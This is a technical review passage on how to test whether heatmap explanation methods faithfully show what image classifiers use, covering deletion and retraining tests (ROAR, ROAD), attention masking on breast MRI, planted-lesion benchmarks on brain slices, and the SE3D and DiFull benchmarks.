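A scan with blanked-out voxels is unlike any scan in the training data. The network's score may fall because it has lost information or because the scan is unfamiliar, and the curve of score against voxels removed looks the same in both cases.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how large the second effect can be. Replacing a random 90% of the pixels in each ImageNet photograph with the average colour cut a ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.68% to 0.5%. New networks trained on photographs damaged in the same way reached 63.53%. The remaining pixels therefore held enough information for 63.53% accuracy, so losing the other pixels' information can explain at most 13 of the 76 percentage points that the original network lost.

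*A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) likewise concludes that unnatural inputs and lost information both contribute to the drop.

Removing voxels from a brain scan can also mimic disease. Fluid is dark on a T1-weighted scan and fills the space left by shrinking tissue, so setting the hippocampus to zero makes it look as if it has wasted away completely. An Alzheimer's network that relies on the hippocampus may then give a higher score, which the deletion test would count against a correct map.

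Z-scoring the scan can reverse the problem, because zero then means average brightness. A ventricle set to zero turns grey and looks filled with tissue, so a network that associates large ventricles with old age might predict a younger brain. Setting voxels to zero is therefore a different experiment depending on how the scan was scaled.

### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues proposed a test called ROAR (RemOve And Retrain). It computes a heatmap for every training and test image, replaces the top-ranked fraction of each image with the average colour, and trains a new network from scratch on the altered images so that they are not unfamiliar to it. If the new network does much worse than the original, the removed pixels were informative.

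The best-known methods, gradient saliency, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation, did worse than a random ranking on three photograph collections, at every fraction removed. Ordinary SmoothGrad did no better. Two variants of SmoothGrad far outperformed the random ranking. One squares the noisy gradients before averaging them, and the other takes their variance.

But ROAR measures something different from the deletion test, as the paper's own artificial data show. Each example has 16 features that share a noise signal, and only the first four also contain the signal that determines the class. Hooker and colleagues tested the worst possible ranking, which puts the 12 uninformative features first. Accuracy fell quickly as these features were removed without retraining, but with retraining it stayed flat until all 12 (75% of the features) were gone and the informative ones began to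 be removed. Hooker and colleagues take this as a success for ROAR and a failure for plain deletion.

But the 12 features are suppressors. A good linear model uses them to cancel the shared noise, so its accuracy falls when they are removed. A retrained model can learn to cancel the noise using the four remaining features. Plain deletion correctly showed that the original model depended on the suppressors, while ROAR showed that the data contained enough information without them. Retraining therefore doesn't test what the original network used. *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* similarly notes that ROAR concerns the variables that matter for a model's accuracy and doesn't explain any specific prediction.

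ROAR also misses important voxels when others can replace them. If a map highlights only the left hippocampus, a retrained network can use the right hippocampus instead, and accuracy may barely change. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this limit and recommend measuring accuracy after removing several different fractions of the input, because it may drop sharply once the last redundant feature is removed.

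The shape of a map also affects its ROAR result. Neighbouring pixels are similar, so removing scattered pixels leaves much more of the information behind than removing a solid patch. Hooker and colleagues noticed that their two winning methods tended to remove whole objects. In *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), Grad-CAM did slightly better on ROAR than the paper's own, finer maps, and smoothing the finer maps removed the difference. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) tested this more widely and found that blurring a map improved its ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons, even though a blurred map is computed from the original and so cannot contain more information about the network. In 3D, this effect would favour Grad-CAM, whose cells each cover thousands of voxels.

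Retraining also takes a lot of computation. Hooker and colleagues trained five networks on each of 540 damaged datasets, including those in which they kept the top pixels instead of removing them, for a total of 2,700 training runs. A 3D study that used one heatmap method, removed five different fractions of the voxels and repeated each training five times would need 25 runs, plus a heatmap for every training scan.

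### Filling the holes less visibly

Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, found another problem with ROAR. The shape of the removed area can reveal the class. For example, an Alzheimer's map might tend to highlight the temporal lobe in patients and the frontal lobe in controls. A network retrained after removal could then diagnose people from the location of the hole. Its accuracy would stay high, and the map would score badly on ROAR because it differs between the groups.

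They express this with mutual information, written I(A; B), which measures how much knowing A tells you about B. Let C be the class, M the mask of removed pixels, and x′ the image after filling. Then

$$I(x';C)=I(C;x'\mid M)+I(C;M)-I(C;M\mid x')$$

The left side limits how accurate a retrained network can be. The first term on the right is the information in the pixel values, which the test is supposed to measure. The second is the information in the mask alone, and the third is the information the mask would add to the filled image. If every hole is filled with the same flat colour, anyone can recover the mask from the image, so the third term is zero and the whole second term is included in the result.

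The leak was large in practice. On CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs, a network given only the black-and-white masks reached almost 80% accuracy with one of the methods, compared with 85% for a network given the full images.

Their remedy, ROAD (RemOve And Debias), fills the holes so that they are hard to spot. It sets each missing pixel to a weighted average of its eight neighbours, weighting the four direct neighbours by 1/6 each and the four diagonal ones by 1/12 each. Because some of those neighbours may also be missing, ROAD solves the equations for all the missing pixels together. It then adds a little noise. In one dimension, two missing values between 100 and 40 would become 80 and 60 before the noise is added.

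The new filling made the results much more consistent. Rong and colleagues ranked eight heatmap methods twice, first by removing the most relevant pixels first and then by removing the least relevant first. With flat filling and retraining, the two rankings had a correlation of −0.01, so a method's place in one did not predict its place in the other. With the new filling, the correlation was 0.61. Retraining also became nearly unnecessary, because rankings with and without it correlated at 0.84 for one order and 0.94 for the other. Skipping it cut the time to test one method from 65 minutes to 33 seconds.

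ROAD isn't a complete solution for brain scans. If the highlighted voxels are scattered, interpolating from their neighbours restores nearly the original scan, so the test removes almost nothing. If the map highlights a whole hippocampus, interpolation fills the hole with a smooth blend of the surrounding tissue and fluid, which is less abnormal than a black hole but still isn't a real hippocampus. A 3D version also needs weights for up to 26 neighbours and a noise level that suits the scanner. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* found that blurring usually improves a map's ROAD result too.

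### Removing regions or attention

Another option is to remove whole anatomical regions, as the UK Biobank benchmark also does, or compact blocks of voxels called *supervoxels*. This avoids leaving thousands of isolated holes and suits the claims people make, which are usually about regions. The comparison must account for size, since removing the cerebellum will do more damage than removing the amygdala whatever the network relies on. A region may also contain a few decisive voxels and many irrelevant ones, which this test cannot separate.

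The choice of filling still matters. *Interpretable Representations in Explainable AI* (2020) compared eight ways of colouring over segments of a photograph and found that filling each segment with its own average colour hid less from the network than using one fixed colour for all. The effect was stronger with smaller segments. In a brain scan, filling the ventricles with their own average could make the test almost useless for them, because they are uniformly dark and their size and shape would remain visible. Replacing a region with the same region from a healthy brain avoids this, but it may leave visible seams, and the result depends on which healthy brain is used.

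Vision transformers make it possible to remove parts of an image without inventing replacement values. A transformer divides the image into patches and combines information from them using weights called *attention*. *Attention masking* sets the weights of the removed patches to zero, which excludes them from the calculation. Convolutional networks, which include most of the brain-imaging networks discussed so far, have no equivalent mechanism. Masking also doesn't entirely solve the problem of unfamiliar inputs, because a transformer that always had every patch in training may behave oddly when half of them are missing.

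### Four ways of masking a breast MRI

Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, compared attention masking with three kinds of filling on 3D breast MRI. They used 1,022 scans of single breasts, each labelled as having no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one. They trained on 792 scans, validated on 114 and tested on 116, keeping each patient's scans in the same group. Their transformer processes the slices one at a time and then combines them.

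Two of the seven heatmap methods, Last-layer Attention and Attention Rollout, use only the attention weights, so they give one map per scan regardless of class. The other five, Grad-SAM, Gradient Attention Rollout, GMAR, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM, also use gradients and give a separate map for each class.

For the test, they removed patches in steps of 5% and calculated the area under the confidence curve. "Black" and "white" meant values of −10 and 10 on z-scored scans, which lie outside the range of any test scan. The third filling was the lowest value in each scan. Lower areas are better:

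| Removal | Random order | Grad-CAM | Gradient Attention Rollout | HiResCAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.355 | 0.347 | 0.346 | 0.358 |
| White | 0.409 | 0.332 | 0.342 | 0.383 |
| Lowest value in the scan | 0.476 | 0.323 | 0.327 | 0.388 |
| Attention masking | 0.512 | 0.336 | 0.336 | 0.417 |

With black masking, Grad-CAM is hardly distinguishable from random order, and HiResCAM looks slightly worse than random. With attention masking, Grad-CAM is ahead of random order by 0.176. Grad-CAM's own area barely changed between the two tests, so the difference comes mainly from the random control. Black patches seem to ruin the prediction wherever they are, which would keep any map from beating random order by much. An area of 0.355 is close to the one third that a three-class network would average if its output no longer depended on the scan.

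Poolpol and colleagues conclude that filling voxels with a fixed intensity makes the methods look similar to random masking. Their table supports this for black, but less so for the other fill values. Filling with the lowest value in the scan separated Grad-CAM from random order by 0.153, nearly as much as attention masking did. This could be useful for convolutional networks, but in a brain scan the lowest value can also pass for fluid or missing tissue.

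The ranking of the top two methods is less certain than their advantage over random order. Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout tied over the whole curve, and Gradient Attention Rollout was ahead over the first 30% of patches (0.110 against 0.117). The confidence intervals overlap in every case, but they were calculated separately for each method. Because all methods were tested on the same scans, a paired comparison might have distinguished them better.

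Poolpol and colleagues also show that it is unfair to compare the two families directly. A deletion test tracks the confidence in one class, which gives an advantage to a map made for that class. They therefore built a version of each gradient method that averages its maps over all three classes. With attention masking, the areas were:

| Method | Map for one class | Map averaged over classes |
|---|---|---|
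| Grad-CAM | 0.336 | 0.475 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.336 | 0.409 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.412 | 0.403 |
| HiResCAM | 0.417 | 0.421 |
| GMAR (L1 version) | 0.445 | 0.444 |
| Last-layer Attention | – | 0.407 |
| Attention Rollout | – | 0.413 |

Grad-CAM easily outperforms Last-layer Attention when it is given the class but does clearly worse when it isn't, so much of its advantage comes from the class information. That isn't a flaw if the user wants to know why the network predicted "malignant", but a single ranking of all seven methods would mix two questions. Poolpol and colleagues also acknowledge that the averaged versions are only one way to make a fair comparison.

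The network was right for only 57% of the test scans. Poolpol and colleagues argue that this doesn't matter in principle, since a faithful map should show what a network does even if the network is bad. In practice, when the network's confidence starts low, it can't drop as far as voxels are removed, which makes the curves harder to tell apart. The ranking also may not carry over to a better network.

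### Faithful maps of brain activity

The largest comparison on whole-brain data so far in this account comes from functional MRI, which records changes in blood oxygen as a sign of brain activity. Thomas, Ré and Poldrack (2023), in *Benchmarking explanation methods for mental state decoding with deep learning models*, trained 3D convolutional networks to recognize what a person was doing or feeling from one map of brain activity per trial. They used three datasets:

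| Dataset | People | States to tell apart | Mean test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pain and rejection | 58 | heat, social rejection | 89.3% |
| Movement | 44 | left or right hand, left or right foot, tongue | 96.2% |
| Working memory | 44 | images of bodies, faces, places, tools | 77.8% |

They trained ten networks per dataset and computed heatmaps with nine methods. To test faithfulness, they set a growing share of the highest-ranked voxels to zero, up to 50%, and recorded the share at which accuracy first fell to chance. Zero is a more natural placeholder here than in a structural scan, because in an activity map it means no measured response.

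Accuracy fell fastest when the removed voxels were those highlighted by DeepLift, DeepLift SHAP (which averages DeepLift over many reference scans), Integrated Gradients, LRP or Input × Gradient. It fell more slowly for gradient saliency, SmoothGrad, Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM. The randomization tests gave almost the opposite result, with heatmaps from gradient saliency, Guided Backpropagation, Guided Grad-CAM and DeepLift SHAP changing most when the weights or labels were random. DeepLift SHAP was therefore the only method that did well on every test except agreement with other evidence.

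Some of this reversal may come from how Thomas and colleagues measured similarity. They used mutual information, which detects any relationship between two maps, including one between the magnitudes of their values regardless of sign. Methods that multiply by the input keep the input's outline after scrambling, as the bird photographs showed, and that outline would raise the mutual information. Guided Backpropagation's good result has the same limit as its pass in Yona and Greenfeld's test, because both tests compared against a completely random network.

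A study's recommendations can depend heavily on which tests it includes. The same authors' earlier preprint, *Comparing interpretation methods in mental state decoding analyses with deep learning models* (Thomas, Ré and Poldrack, 2022), recommended LRP alongside DeepLift and Integrated Gradients for understanding a network's decisions. The journal version added the randomization tests and no longer recommended LRP.

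They also compared the heatmaps with a standard analysis that tests each voxel separately for a link to the mental state, and with a meta-analysis tool based on 13,459 publications. The less faithful methods agreed better with both. For faces, for example, nearly all methods highlighted the fusiform face area, a region known to respond to faces. But the standard analysis also found activity in parts of the temporal and parietal lobes, which appeared mostly in the gradient-based maps.

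Thomas and colleagues explain this by redundancy. Activity in neighbouring voxels rises and falls together, so a network can recognize a face from a few of the voxels that respond to it. A faithful map would colour only those few, while the standard analysis colours every voxel with a link to the state. This is a real-data example of the earlier distinction between dependence and association. The explanation is plausible, but the comparison does not prove it, because nobody knows which of the redundant voxels these networks used. A map could also disagree with the standard analysis because the map is wrong.

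Thomas and colleagues' faithfulness measure rests on the doubtful assumption that when accuracy falls to chance, all the information the network relied on is gone. Accuracy sometimes fell below chance, because occlusion made the network classify the maps as a different state. With two states, accuracy falling from 89% to 20% passes through 50% while the scan still contains plenty of information, though it is now misleading. The measure can still rank the methods, because it shows which one changes the network's decisions fastest.

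### When explanation and test share a removal method

Some heatmap methods work by removing parts of the scan and measuring how the network's output changes. A test that removes parts in the same way favours these methods, because their heatmaps already come from much the same measurement.

In *Efficient KernelSHAP Explanations for Patch-based 3D Medical Image Segmentation*, Brioso, Sichili and colleagues (2026) study a network that outlines lymph nodes and the spleen in whole-body CT scans for planning radiotherapy. To explain an outline, they divide the surrounding volume into units, switch off random combinations of units and record a score for each combination. KernelSHAP then fits a linear model to estimate how much each unit contributes to the score. They used 1,000 combinations when the units were whole organs and 2,000 when the units were smaller, which took 1 to 2.5 hours per scan.

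Switching off a unit meant setting it to −1024, which represents air on the CT brightness scale. The faithfulness test then removed units the same way, in order of their values, and measured the same score. Brioso and colleagues openly describe the result as validation under the exact perturbation used for the explanations.

Filling the highlighted units with air can't separate the effect of the air from the loss of the original tissue. Suppose the network draws a poor outline whenever a block of air appears next to the spleen, because it never saw such a thing in training. KernelSHAP gives high values to the units next to the spleen. When the test fills them with air, the outline fails and the map scores well, even though the network may not use the tissue in those units in the unaltered scan. The test does confirm that KernelSHAP correctly predicts the effect of air blocks, which is worth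 checking. Filling the units with plausible tissue would be more informative, and Brioso and colleagues plan to try a filling of that kind.

A second problem is that the scores depend on the kind of unit removed. Brioso and colleagues compared whole organs, regular supervoxels that ignore anatomy, and hybrid supervoxels cut along organ boundaries. When the score measured overlap with the original outline, the mean drop was 0.99 for regular supervoxels, 0.26 for hybrid ones and 0.20 for whole organs. But regular supervoxels can contain the tissue that the network is supposed to outline, and deleting the spleen, for example, also removes its outline. They warn that such scores mix up the quality of the explanation with the choice of units. Regular supervoxels still ranked first on this score after they rescaled the curves. Hybrid supervoxels ranked first for false positives, where the network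 outlines tissue that it did not outline in the original scan. These results come from eight test scans.

Deletion tests can be circular, favouring maps that were themselves made by masking parts of the image. *Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion* (Sakib, Aranya and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark on photographs, included a map made by masking squares of a grid and recording how much the network's confidence in the target region fell. This map ranked first on the deletion test, which measured the same fall in confidence, while a pooled gradient map ranked first on insertion. Sakib and colleagues attributed the insertion result to that test favouring broader maps and decided not to rank methods by insertion alone, but the same caution should apply to deletion.

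A weaker form of the problem may affect the functional MRI results. In the earlier example of the two investments, Input × Gradient gives $105,000 and $10,000, which are exactly the losses caused by setting each investment to zero. Gradient saliency correctly measures sensitivity, but it ranks the second investment higher, so the one that causes the smaller loss is removed first. Several of the methods that Thomas and colleagues found faithful measure a change from zero in some form, and the test set voxels to zero, which may have favored those methods. This can't fully explain the results, because DeepLift SHAP also did well with real scans as its references. Repeating the test with voxels replaced by another person's activity would show how much it explains.

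### What to decide before looking at the curves

Anyone who tries several fillings, orders and ranges can usually find one in which the preferred map wins. So a study should write down the following choices before it computes a single curve:

- **The score.** It should name the class and use the value before the softmax as well as the probability, which hardly moves while the network is very confident.
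- **The unit.** Voxels, patches and regions give different answers. All methods in a comparison need the same units, and for a segmentation network the units should not contain the target unless the study removes it on purpose.
- **The filling.** At least two are needed, one of which the heatmap method did not use itself. It helps to look at twenty filled scans with a radiologist first. If they look like atrophy, the filling is unsuitable for an Alzheimer's network.
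- **The order and range.** Both orders are worth running, with a fixed step size, and with the first 10% or 20% reported separately if the published picture shows only the brightest voxels.
- **The controls.** Random voxels leave scattered holes, while most maps leave clumps, so the random control should remove clumps of the same size. An edge filter and a blurred copy of the map are cheap additions. If the blurred copy wins, the test is rewarding smoothness.
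- **The comparison.** The study should compare each map with its control on the same scan, average the differences by person, and keep maps made for one class apart from maps that ignore the class.
- **The failing result.** For example, a study could declare in advance that a map fails if its mean drop does not exceed that of the clumped control under both fillings.

With steps of 5%, two fillings, both orders and twenty random controls, the test takes 880 runs of the network per scan, 800 of them for the controls. That is a lot of computation for a test that few papers do, but the network needs no retraining, and a study with many scans can use fewer controls per scan.

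## Testing with signals planted in the images

A deletion test has to fill the regions it removes, and any filling has its own effect on the network. Researchers can avoid this by planting a known pattern, such as an artificial lesion, in the images before training. They make the pattern determine the class and train a network to predict the class. If nothing else differs between the classes, a network that classifies new images correctly must have used the pattern. The pattern's location then serves as the ground-truth mask, and the network never processes an image unlike those it was trained on.

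Heatmap tests are more informative when the images also contain objects that don't affect the answer. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* used rendered scenes of three to ten simple objects, each paired with questions about the objects. For 39,761 of the questions, a single object determines the answer. The mask marking the relevant objects changes with the question, even for the same scene, so a heatmap that just traces every object can't score well.

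### What the scores reward

*Relevance mass accuracy* (RMA) is the share of a heatmap's total absolute relevance that falls inside the mask M:

$$\text{RMA}=\frac{\sum_{v\in M}|R_v|}{\sum_{v}|R_v|}$$

Other scores use only the ranking of the voxels. *Top-n precision* is the share of the n highest-ranked voxels that lie inside the mask, where n is the number of voxels in the mask. The *pointing game* checks whether the highest-ranked voxel is inside the mask. The *F1 score*, also called the Dice score, applies a cut-off to the map and measures how much the highlighted area overlaps the mask. It is twice the number of voxels they share, divided by the sum of their sizes.

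Suppose a lesion fills 10 voxels of a 1,000-voxel scan. Three invented maps show how far the scores can diverge:

| Map | RMA | Top-n precision | Pointing game | Best F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the lesion, nothing elsewhere | 1.00 | 0.50 | hit | 0.67 |
| Whole lesion at 10, every other voxel at 1 | 0.09 | 1.00 | hit | 1.00 |
| Whole lesion at 10, one stray voxel at 11 | 0.90 | 0.90 | miss | 0.95 |

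RMA is high when the map's background is empty, even if the map covers only part of the lesion, which is fair to a network that uses only that part. But a 3D scan has so much background that even faint relevance spread across it lowers the score sharply. Top-n precision and F1 aren't affected by this faint relevance, but they penalize partial coverage. The pointing game depends on a single voxel, and in photographs, always guessing the centre does well because the main object is usually there.

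The scores should also be compared with chance. A uniform heatmap has an RMA equal to the fraction of the volume that the mask covers, which is 0.01 here. An RMA of 0.09 is therefore nine times chance for this lesion, but it would be below chance for a lesion that filled a tenth of the scan.

### The same lesions on noise and on brain slices

Budding, Eitel and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating saliency methods on artificial data with different background types*, asked whether the background affects how well heatmaps find a lesion. They made two datasets of 140 × 192 pixel images, one with smooth artificial noise as the background and the other with 2D MRI slices from the Human Connectome Project, a collection of brain scans of healthy adults. Images in one class had no lesion, and images in the other had two circular lesions, each 10 pixels wide. The lesions had the same shapes and positions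 in both datasets.

For each dataset, they trained a small convolutional network three times on 42,000 images and kept the best one. Mean test accuracy was 98.3% on the noise data and 94.2% on the MRI data. They computed heatmaps for 200 images with lesions using eight methods: gradient saliency, two LRP rules, deep Taylor decomposition (a relative of LRP), Guided Backpropagation, its predecessor DeConvNet, PatternNet, and its variant PatternAttribution.

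One of the three scores Budding and colleagues used was the area under the ROC curve, the probability that a random lesion pixel ranks above a random background pixel. Nearly every method scored well on it, including some whose maps looked bad. This happened because the lesions are small. Two of them together cover about 157 of 26,880 pixels. If a map ranks 500 background pixels above all the lesion pixels and the rest below them, the area under the curve is still 0.98, although none of the 157 brightest pixels belongs to a lesion. Average precision, the mean of the precision at each lesion pixel in the ranking, would be 0.13 for the same map. Budding and colleagues consider both average precision and precision at a cut-off that excludes 99% of the background more reliable than the area under the curve.

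On these two stricter scores, which the paper shows only in plots, gradient saliency did relatively well on both backgrounds. LRP with its basic rule did well on MRI and less well on noise, while PatternNet did better on noise. Guided Backpropagation, DeConvNet and PatternNet mostly reproduced the background. Gradient saliency, basic LRP and PatternAttribution also highlighted spots that looked like lesions in images that had none, mostly in the MRI slices.

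Budding and colleagues attribute the differences between datasets to the background. That is likely, but they explained only one network per dataset, so some of the differences may come from the particular networks. The spots in lesion-free images are also hard to judge, because it isn't clear what a correct map for "no lesion" would highlight. The scores require a non-empty mask, so they cover only the images with lesions.

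### Round against irregular lesions

Oliveira, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking the influence of pre-training on explanation performance in MR image classification*, put lesions in both classes to avoid this difficulty. Each slice had three to five lesions, all round or all irregular, and the network had to say which. They measured roundness by comparing a lesion's area A with its perimeter p:

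$$\text{compactness}=\frac{4\pi A}{p^2}$$

A circle scores 1 for roundness and a square 0.79. Round lesions had to score above 0.8 and irregular ones below 0.4. The backgrounds were again slices from the Human Connectome Project, and the first training set had 24,924 of them.

Medical datasets are small, so researchers often train a network on another task first and then adjust some of its layers to the medical one. Oliveira and colleagues compared two pretrained versions of VGG-16, one trained to classify ImageNet photographs and the other to tell male from female brains in MRI slices without lesions. They adjusted each version to the lesion task in five settings, which ranged from changing only the first block of layers to changing the whole network. They ran each setting with 15 random seeds and kept the most accurate networks.

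The study applied gradient saliency, Integrated Gradients, Gradient SHAP (which averages gradients at random points between a baseline and the image), DeepLift, LRP, Deconvolution and Guided Backpropagation. It took the absolute values of the resulting heatmaps and computed top-n precision on the 2,371 test images that every network had classified correctly. Two edge filters and an untrained network served as controls.

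All networks exceeded 90% accuracy except those with only the first block adjusted. The ImageNet networks were more accurate than the MRI networks, but their heatmaps showed the lesions less accurately when only the first one or two blocks had been adjusted. Deconvolution heatmaps of the ImageNet networks showed a regular grid over the whole brain. More accurate networks generally had better heatmaps, but among networks of similar accuracy, those first trained on MRI consistently had better heatmaps.

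Two networks with the same architecture, task and accuracy can get different scores from the same method, which matters for anyone comparing published heatmaps. But the result doesn't show whether the method or the network is responsible. The artificial lesions were multiplied into the slice, so pixels outside a lesion can help the network work out what the tissue under it looked like. A faithful map would highlight these pixels, called suppressors, and so have lower precision. Perhaps the ImageNet networks used more of them.

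Oliveira and colleagues also found that, within each method, maps for single images ranged from very good to very poor, even though every image in the comparison was correctly classified. A method that does well on average can therefore still produce a poor map for an individual patient.

Oliveira and colleagues ran LRP with Captum's default settings, which probably make it close to Input × Gradient, so their result provides little evidence about LRP with composite rules.

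### SE3D and the CAM methods in 3D

Both lesion studies used 2D slices. *SE3D* (2024) is a benchmark for networks that process whole volumes, and it relies on objects and tumours with known outlines rather than on planted lesions. It has five datasets:

- **shapenet-binary**: a computer model of a chair or a table in a grid of 32 × 32 × 32 voxels
- **shapenet-pairs**: two such grids side by side, one with the object to classify (an airplane or a bench) and one with an irrelevant object
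- **scannet-isolated** and **scannet-crop**: chairs and tables from scans of real rooms, without and with their surroundings
- **brats-halves**: about 300 brain tumour scans, cut down the middle so that the network has to tell halves with a tumour from halves without one

A network with three convolutional blocks reached 98.9% accuracy on shapenet-binary, about 92% on the two room datasets and 79.6% on brats-halves. The same approach failed for kidney and lung tumours because no adequate classifier could be trained.

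SE3D has three main measures. *VxAP* is average precision over voxels. *MaxF1* is the mean F1 score at the best single cut-off for the whole dataset. *Max3DBoxAcc* draws a box around the largest connected highlighted area and another around the object. It counts a hit if their intersection is at least half of their union, again with the best cut-off. The benchmark covers Grad-CAM, two variants of it (Grad-CAM++ and HiResCAM), and two methods made for 3D data, Respond-CAM and Saliency Tubes:

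| Method | Chairs and tables: VxAP | MaxF1 | Max3DBoxAcc | Tumours: VxAP | MaxF1 | Max3DBoxAcc |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.38 | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.00 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.00 |
| HiResCAM | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.00 |
| Respond-CAM | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| Saliency Tubes | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.19 |

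Four of the five methods never produced an acceptable box around a tumour. The paper praises both methods made for 3D, Saliency Tubes and Respond-CAM, but its scores support this only for Saliency Tubes. Respond-CAM ranked last on the tumours.

On the chair and table tests, Grad-CAM++ and Respond-CAM had an F1 of 0.18 at their best cut-off, with a recall of 1.00 and a precision of about 0.10. They highlighted the entire object, along with about nine voxels outside it for every voxel inside. Marking every voxel in the grid would give the same F1 if the object filled a tenth of the grid. SE3D doesn't include this comparison as a control, so it is easy to mistake 0.18 for partial success.

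*SE3D* compares these results with 2D benchmarks, where box accuracy reaches 0.78 and average precision 0.63, but cautions that the two aren't directly comparable. Part of the gap comes from geometry. If a predicted box has the right size but is off by 15% of its width along each axis, the intersection over union is 0.57 in 2D, which counts as a hit, and 0.44 in 3D, which counts as a miss. According to the paper, VxAP and MaxF1 don't have this problem. But their chance levels depend on how much of the image the object fills, and an object that spans half the image along each axis fills a quarter of a 2D image and an eighth of a 3D one.

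A low overlap also doesn't prove that a map is wrong. A network can tell a chair from a table by the backrest alone, or by the empty space above a tabletop where a backrest would be. A tumour can push the ventricles aside, which gives the network evidence outside the tumour mask. The shapenet-pairs dataset avoids most of this problem because nothing in the irrelevant half helps identify the class. On this dataset, the methods put 71% to 79% of their total relevance in the correct half, compared with 50% for a uniform map.

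Heatmaps have low overlap with real tumours in other work too. *Bridging visual saliency and large language models for explainable deep learning* (2026) reports mean Dice scores on brain MRI of 0.25 for Grad-CAM and 0.38 for Grad-CAM++. These scores are optimistic because the cut-off was tuned for each image to match its tumour mask, which would not be available for a new patient.

Few researchers seem to have used SE3D since its publication. It also leaves out gradient saliency, Input × Gradient and LRP, so readers can't use it to choose between those methods and Grad-CAM.

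### Regions that cannot affect the output

*Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2023) presents a way to identify some relevance that is certainly wrong. The tests use networks that classify photographs, with four images arranged in a 2 × 2 grid. In an older test, the grid pointing game, the network processes the whole grid, and the test measures the share of positive relevance that falls in the cell showing the class in question. A uniform map scores 0.25. But if two cells contain different breeds of dog, features of one dog can raise the network's score for the other breed, and a faithful map would then highlight both cells.

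In DiFull, a stricter version of the test, the network processes each of the grid's four cells separately and has a separate output for each. The other three cells cannot influence a given cell's output, so any relevance assigned to them for that output is an error. The grid has images of the same class in two opposite corners to catch methods that highlight everything resembling the class.

Grad-CAM failed in this situation because it averages each filter's derivatives over all positions. Suppose a filter has an activation of 4 in both the top-left and bottom-right corners, but the score depends only on the top left. The derivative is 1 in the top left and 0 in the bottom right. Grad-CAM averages these into a weight of 0.5 and applies it everywhere, so both corners get a value of 2. HiResCAM multiplies each activation by its own derivative, which gives 4 in the top left and 0 in the bottom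 right.

Gradient-based methods were almost perfect on DiFull, since the derivative for a disconnected pixel is zero. But on the ordinary grid, most of them spread positive relevance almost evenly when applied to the whole network, down to the pixels. Much of Grad-CAM's apparent advantage there came from being applied only to the last layers. Input × Gradient and Integrated Gradients localized about as well as Grad-CAM when Rao and colleagues computed them at the same late layer. Heavy blurring also helped both methods in a network without batch normalization, but didn't help Input × Gradient in networks with it.

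LRP did best overall, with the epsilon rule on the fully connected layers and z-plus on most of the convolutional ones. When the gamma rule replaced z-plus, LRP localized poorly for γ up to 0.01 and well at higher values. Rao and colleagues explain that rules favouring positive contributions preserve the signs assigned at the last layer, where localization is easy, and that the grid score counts only positive relevance. This fits Sixt and colleagues' finding that, under such combinations of rules, the later layers control how bright each region is but not its fine detail. Because grid cells are very large, a map can score well even if its fine detail carries no information about the class.

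LRP's good result on DiFull also depends on how the network is written. Suppose a score is x₁ + x₃ − x₃, with a separate hidden unit for each term, and both voxels are 1. The third voxel has no influence because its two terms cancel. The z-plus rule drops the negative term and gives x₁ and x₃ half of the relevance each, while LRP-0 correctly gives x₃ none. Rao and colleagues show that adding cancelling terms like these can direct relevance to pixels that have no effect on the output.

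"Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods" calls passing DiFull necessary but not sufficient, because the test doesn't check whether the relevance inside the correct cell is in the right place. A 3D version would be easy to build. The network could process the two hemispheres separately and base its score only on the left one. Any relevance on the right would then be an error.

### Controls for a planted lesion

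An artificial lesion may be much easier to find than disease. Oliveira and colleagues planted lesions that resemble white matter hyperintensities, small areas of damage common in older brains. But the planted lesions are brighter than their surroundings, and real hyperintensities usually look dark, if they are visible at all, on the T1-weighted scans used in the study. Alzheimer's disease mostly thins and shrinks tissue, and this change has no outline to serve as a mask. A benchmark should therefore repeat the test with blurred edges and at several contrasts, including one low enough to reduce accuracy to that of the real task. The dataset has a contrast setting, but Oliveira and colleagues tested only one value.

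A map that has nothing to do with the network can also highlight bright lesions. In these test images, all the lesions in a slice belong to the same class, so a map that highlights every bright spot would get a perfect score without distinguishing round lesions from irregular ones. Edge filters and the raw image are useful controls. A better design adds decoys, such as lesions of a third shape that appear equally often in both classes, and leaves them out of the mask.

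It also matters whether the scan is normalized before or after the signal is planted. If a program z-scores the scan after planting a bright lesion, the lesion raises the mean and every other voxel becomes slightly darker. Voxels across the whole scan then carry information about the class, so a heatmap that highlights areas outside the lesion mask isn't necessarily wrong. Budding and colleagues avoided this by normalizing their backgrounds first.

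Even when a lesion is planted well, we don't know which part of it the network uses. Roundness, for example, is visible at the border, and a rim one pixel thick makes up only 36% of the area of a circle 10 pixels wide. A map that faithfully showed only the rim would have an RMA of 1 but a top-n precision of about 0.36. For a sphere of the same width, the rim makes up 49% of the volume.

A good solution to this problem, which none of these studies used, is to remove a planted lesion by putting back the tissue from the original scan. Ordinary deletion tests have no equally good replacement for the deleted region. If a slice has five lesions, restoring the tissue under one leaves a slice with four, which is still a normal image for the network. The drop in the score before the softmax measures how much that lesion mattered, and the researcher can check whether lesions with larger drops also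 have more relevance. Restoring only the centre or only the rim of a lesion gives similar information, although the result looks less like a training image.

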